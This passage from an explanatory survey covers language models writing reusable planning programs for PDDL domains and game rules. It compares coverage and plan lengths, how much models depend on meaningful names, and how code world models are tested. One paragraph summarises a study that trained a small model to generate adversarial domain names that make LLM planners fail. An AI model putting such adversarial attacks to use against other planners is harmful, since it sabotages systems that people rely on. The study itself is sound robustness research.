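Language models can help with the rereading, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known faults or corrections, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors it was looking for, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Their help could still be useful for a planning domain, which may have only a few dozen constraints to check.

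These numbers don't carry over directly to planning, because the mathematical statements were mostly translated from ordinary language, whereas a script translates the PDDL rules. But people wrote the constraints by hand from generators and descriptions, which leaves room for the same kinds of mistake. The invariant about nuts shows how easily a formal statement can differ from its author's description of it. Stein and colleagues explain that once every nut is loose, this invariant makes it unnecessary to add that none is tightened. But "or" in logic includes the case where both are true, so the invariant as they print it allows a nut to be loose and tightened at once. This does no harm, since the program would tighten such a nut, and another constraint may rule it out anyway.

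The PDDL rules can also be wrong about the world, and no Lean proof can detect that. In Spanner, tightening a nut always works, but on a real site a nut might be stuck. The man would then be at the gate with some nuts tight, some loose and some of his spanners used up. If he still has enough good spanners, the program would probably still work, because it skips tight nuts and uses whatever spanners he is carrying. But the theorem covers only tasks in which every nut starts loose, so it does not guarantee the new plan he needs.

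## When a program can replace the model and when it cannot

All 12 programs with proofs are for domains where a simple strategy works. A program can replace a language model only if such a strategy exists, the model can find it, the user can accept plans that are longer than necessary, and there is some way to check the results. Ferry meets all these conditions, but many other domains don't.

### Domains without a simple program

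Ferry suits a program because moving one car never makes it impossible to move another, and the ferry can always undo what it has done. The program can therefore move the cars in any order without backtracking.

In Sokoban, a push can block a corridor that another box needs, and some pushes can't be undone, so a program may have to look far ahead to find out whether a push is safe. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means that a program that could solve every Sokoban puzzle fast would yield fast programs for every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. A program is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Few researchers think such a program for Sokoban is possible.

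Slitherlink is a puzzle in which the player draws a single closed loop along the lines of a grid, and a number in a cell gives how many of that cell's sides belong to the loop. Deciding whether a Slitherlink puzzle has a solution is NP-complete, so researchers don't expect a fast method for that either. A planning program only has to handle puzzles that have a solution, but a fast program that solved all of those within a known time limit could also be used to decide whether any puzzle has a solution. Someone could run it on the puzzle up to the time limit and check any loop it draws. A correct loop would show that the puzzle has a solution, and a wrong loop or a timeout would show that it has none.

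These results are about all puzzles of all sizes. A short program might still solve every task from one particular generator, such as one that only produces Sokoban puzzles with a single box in an empty room. A user only needs a program that works for the tasks they will actually face.

Silver and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a simple program exists before having it write one. For Sokoban, GPT-4 correctly answered that none does, but the researchers suspect it was repeating its training data, because this fact is well known. For Slitherlink, which was part of the 2023 planning competition, GPT-4 didn't recognise the problem. Two domains with the same correct answer are too few for a proper test, and GPT-4 is now an old model, but these results give little reason to trust a model's judgement of whether a simple program exists.

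It is cheap to test whether a program can replace the model in a given domain. Stein and colleagues paid about $5.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to write programs for 17 domains, three times each, or about 11 cents per run. A successful attempt settles the question, but if the attempt fails, the reason may be unclear, as it was in Rovers and in the logistics domain Beluga. The table shows average coverage with three starts and up to six repairs each.

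| Who or what solved the tasks | Beluga | Rovers |
|---|---|---|
| Programs by GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |
| Programs by Llama 3.3 | 0% | 0% |
| Programs by Qwen3 | 7% | 20% |
| Programs by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% | 60% |
| Conventional planner (FF heuristic, 45 seconds) | 100% | 100% |

The scores in the Rovers column were low in 2025, but Rovers does have a simple program. GPT-5.6-Sol later wrote one and proved it complete, although it had a strategy to start from. The low scores were therefore due to the models and the procedure. We still don't know whether a short program could solve Beluga. The planner's perfect score shows that the tasks are solvable, but it doesn't settle this question because the planner searches for each plan separately.

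### Domains that the model doesn't understand

A language model gets much of its understanding of a domain from the names in the PDDL file. Someone who reads "board" and "sail" has a good idea of how a ferry works before looking at any preconditions. Stein and colleagues measured how much the names matter by giving GPT-4o seven domains, each in three versions that differed only in their names. The first kept the original names. The second used new names that still formed a sensible story. In Ferry, for example, a squirrel jumps between trees and carries one nut at a time. The third used only generic names such as "action_1".

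| Domain | Original names | New meaningful names | Generic names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ferry | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Gripper | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| Heavy | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hiking | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| Miconic | 68% | 67% | 33% |
| Spanner | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Average | 76% | 76% | 35% |

Each figure is the average of three programs, and many programs solve either everything or nothing, so a difference of 33 points can come from a single program. The identical averages of 76% are partly luck, because a large gain in Hiking offset losses in Gripper and Spanner. The drop to 35% is more convincing because coverage fell in five of the seven domains, almost to zero in Ferry and Heavy.

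The squirrel result makes it unlikely that GPT-4o was recalling a Ferry program from training. It could work out a strategy when the story was unfamiliar, but it seems to have needed a story of some kind to work from.

Earlier results with generic names were even worse. GPT-4's average in Silver and colleagues' seven domains fell from 62% to 4%. Murray and colleagues used GenePlan with GPT-4o to write programs for eight domains with generic names, and the programs solved no tasks. Stein and colleagues also used GPT-4o, so their better result is probably due partly to their procedure, which tests the strategy before the code and instructs the model to copy every name exactly.

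Stronger models depend less on meaningful names. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with meaningless names like "p1" and "o3", using DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini models. The policies still solved every task in Ferry, Miconic and Spanner, but did much worse in Blocksworld and Satellite. The heuristics did better without meaningful names in three domains and worse in two, which surprised the researchers, who have no explanation. These scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's because they come from the best of many candidates, and the planner gave the policies a list of possible actions at every step.

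Among models that plan task by task, Gemini 3.1 Pro also did nearly as well with random names. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the small tasks in an older benchmark without help, even though some test sets had misleading or meaningless names.

Names chosen to cause failures can be harder for models than random names. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that make another model's plans fail. They rewarded it for each failed plan and also for names far in meaning from the originals. The names cut planning performance by over 70%, even for some methods designed to be robust. The models often planned badly even though they seemed to understand the domain.

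Bad names are a smaller problem when the model writes a program, because it only has to understand the domain once. A user who knows what the symbols mean can replace them with sensible words before prompting the model, and a script can restore the original names in every plan.

This doesn't help if nobody knows what the symbols mean, for example because a robot learned them from data. Silver and colleagues recommend program-writing methods without language models for such cases. One of these, PG3, searches through lists of if-then rules and doesn't use names. It solved every held-out task in six of their seven domains, including Miconic and Spanner, where GPT-4 had nearly always failed. It solved none in Heavy, because its rules can compare two items but can't express "the heaviest of all". GPT-4 could write Python, which doesn't have this restriction.

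### When plans have to be short

Coverage counts any valid plan as a success, however long it is. DeepSeek's program for Blocksworld, for example, always puts every block on the table before it builds anything. If a tower of 100 blocks already matches the goal, the program takes it apart and rebuilds it. This takes 99 × 4 = 396 actions, although none are necessary.

Stein and colleagues compared plan lengths on tasks that both the best programs and a conventional planner solved. The first row below is for a planner that accepts any plan, and the second is for one that finds the shortest.

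| Programs' plans compared with | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3 | Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans from the FF planner | 1.10 times as long | 1.29 | 1.34 | 1.57 |
| Shortest possible plans | 1.43 times as long | 1.65 | 1.77 | 2.19 |

Plans that are 10% longer on average are a small drawback when the program usually runs faster than the planner. But single plans can be far longer, like some of the Transport plans produced by Chen and colleagues' policies. The comparison with the shortest plans also covers only tasks that the optimal planner could solve in time, which tend to be smaller.

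These programs had no reason to produce short plans, since the prompts said that the strategy didn't have to be optimal. GenePlan, the evolutionary system, does reward short plans. Murray and colleagues scored each method on each task by

score = length of the best plan found by any method / length of this method's plan,

with a score of zero for an unsolved task. The table compares programs from ordinary prompting with GPT-4o, GenePlan's programs (also with GPT-4o), and the planner LAMA with 30 minutes per task.

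| Domain | Ordinary prompting | GenePlan | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hiking | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Ferry | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Gripper | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Miconic | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Research | 0.11 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Trading | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Newspaper delivery | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

A program can solve every task and still produce plans that are much longer than necessary. In Research, a domain about reading papers and running experiments, the program from ordinary prompting solved all 30 tasks, but its score of 0.11 means that its plans were roughly nine times as long as the best ones. GenePlan's plans were about 1.4 times as long as the best ones. When the researchers gave every candidate program the same score, so that GenePlan could not select the better ones, its average score fell to about 0.56.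 Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from selecting programs by plan length.

LAMA's average score partly reflects unsolved tasks. It failed on 13% of the newspaper tasks, which accounts for some of its low score there. In Trading it solved 93% of the tasks and scored 0.93, so when it found a plan, it was about as good as any other method's. The scores also compare methods only with each other. The optimal planner solved no tasks in Research, Trading or newspaper delivery, so nobody knows how close the best plans found in those domains are to the shortest possible.

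GenePlan took about 11 minutes and $1.82 per domain, and its programs then needed about half a second per task. Whether this saves time depends on how slow the planner is. If writing the program takes *T*, the planner takes *p* per task and the program takes *q*, the program is ahead after

*k* > *T* / (*p* − *q*)

tasks. For Trading, where LAMA needed over six minutes per task on average, this means two tasks. For Hiking, where LAMA needed under three seconds, it means 355.

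A simple program that solves every task in a domain may not be enough for users who need the shortest plan. In Blocksworld, finding some plan is easy, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect any fast program to do it for every task. These users still need an optimal planner, and even that may not finish on large tasks.

### Games and other settings without formal rules

Games usually have no PDDL rules, and many involve an opponent, so a fixed list of actions would not work. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a game's rules as Python code, called a code world model. The model receives the written rules and records of a few games played with random moves. It then writes functions that list the legal moves, carry out a move and determine when the game is over. A search algorithm uses this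 code to look ahead and choose moves. The code does the same job as the successor functions in *Thought of Search*, but it can also handle opponents and chance.

A script turns every recorded move into a test. The code must produce the same new state, legal moves and rewards as the real game. The model repairs the code until it passes all the tests or the budget runs out. In games with hidden cards, the model also writes a function that estimates the hidden state from what the player has seen.

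Lehrach and colleagues compared code with search to asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose every move itself in ten games, four of which they had invented so that the model couldn't know them from training. The code with search did at least as well in nine of the ten. Models that choose moves directly often attempt illegal ones, which the code prevents as long as its rules are right. Much stronger models released since may have narrowed the gap.

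Matching every move in a set of random games does not show that a program has the right rules. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) reproduced the advantage of code with search in Connect Four, where it beat the same model playing directly by 29 games to 1. He then added a tie-break rule to a small war game and left it out of the description given to the model. The rule decides only 2.5% of games between random players but about half of the games between good players. Code without the rule could match every recorded move in the test and more than 98% of the states that came up in the search, but it scored 40.4% against an opponent with the full rules, where an equal player would have scored 49.5%.

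The missing rule goes undetected only if none of the random test games triggers it. If *r* is the chance that a random game does and *N* is the number of test games, the expected harm is

harm = loss in play × (1 − *r*)ᴺ.

With *r* = 2.5%, the chance of missing the rule is about 47% for 30 test games and 0.6% for 200. More testing therefore helps to detect this kind of fault, but it didn't help to repair it, because the models never worked out the missing rule from examples, however many they received. They translated rules into code well, but only when they were given the rules in writing.

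The choice of test games can matter more than their number. In a game that Aguilar Martín built to test this, a faulty function for guessing the hidden state passed all 8,156 checks from random games and then lost every real game. Random players had almost never reached the situations where the function was wrong. When he replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game by a competent player, the test found four errors and rejected the function. The Satellite program had a similar problem because the usual generator never switched on an instrument at the start. But in small games with complete written rules, he found that code that passed the tests was also correct in the situations that mattered.

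These games have a referee with the exact rules, so such errors can be measured. A physical robot has no such referee. A simulator can test its program, but the real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one. The robot can compare its sensor readings with what the program predicted after each action, and stop if they differ. This check happens later than a validator's, which is too late if the first mistake breaks something. A program that books tickets on a website has a similar problem when the site changes its forms.

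### Combining programs, planners and models

If some tasks suit a program and others don't, a system can use the program for routine tasks and something else for the rest. With formal rules, the validator can decide which tasks are routine:

```python
def solve(state, goal, sources):
    for source in sources:
        plan = source(state, goal)
        if plan is not None and is_valid(plan, state, goal): return plan
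    return None
```

Here `sources` might contain the planning program, a conventional planner and a language model, ordered from least to most compute. Each would have a time limit and return `None` if it crashes. The validator ensures that the system returns only valid plans, and the system solves every task that any of the sources can solve. For example, if a Satellite task starts with a camera switched on and the program's plan is invalid, the task goes to the planner, which almost always solved such tasks.

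Results from Corrêa and colleagues show that a planner and a model can complement each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu, the strongest planner, had similar totals but did well in different domains. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 Childsnack tasks and the planner 23, while in Rovers Gemini solved 16 and the planner 31. Using the better of the two in each domain would have solved 279 of the 360 tasks, compared with 245 for Gemini alone, and trying both on every task would have solved at least 279.

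Running a planning program before the expensive model would mainly save money. If the program handles 19 tasks out of 20, the model is needed only for the remaining one. That task is likely to be harder than average, though, so the model's usual success rate probably overstates how often it will solve the tasks left to it.

Murray and colleagues suggest having a language model choose between a GenePlan program and a search-based planner for each problem. Chen and colleagues got their best result by making a similar choice once per domain, based on training scores. A model that makes the choice itself would have to identify when a simple program won't work, which GPT-4 failed to do with Slitherlink. Where a validator exists, it is more reliable to run the program first and check its plan. With a program as fast as GenePlan's, a wrong guess wastes about half a second. A game against an opponent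 has no such check, so it may not be clear that the model was needed until the game is lost.
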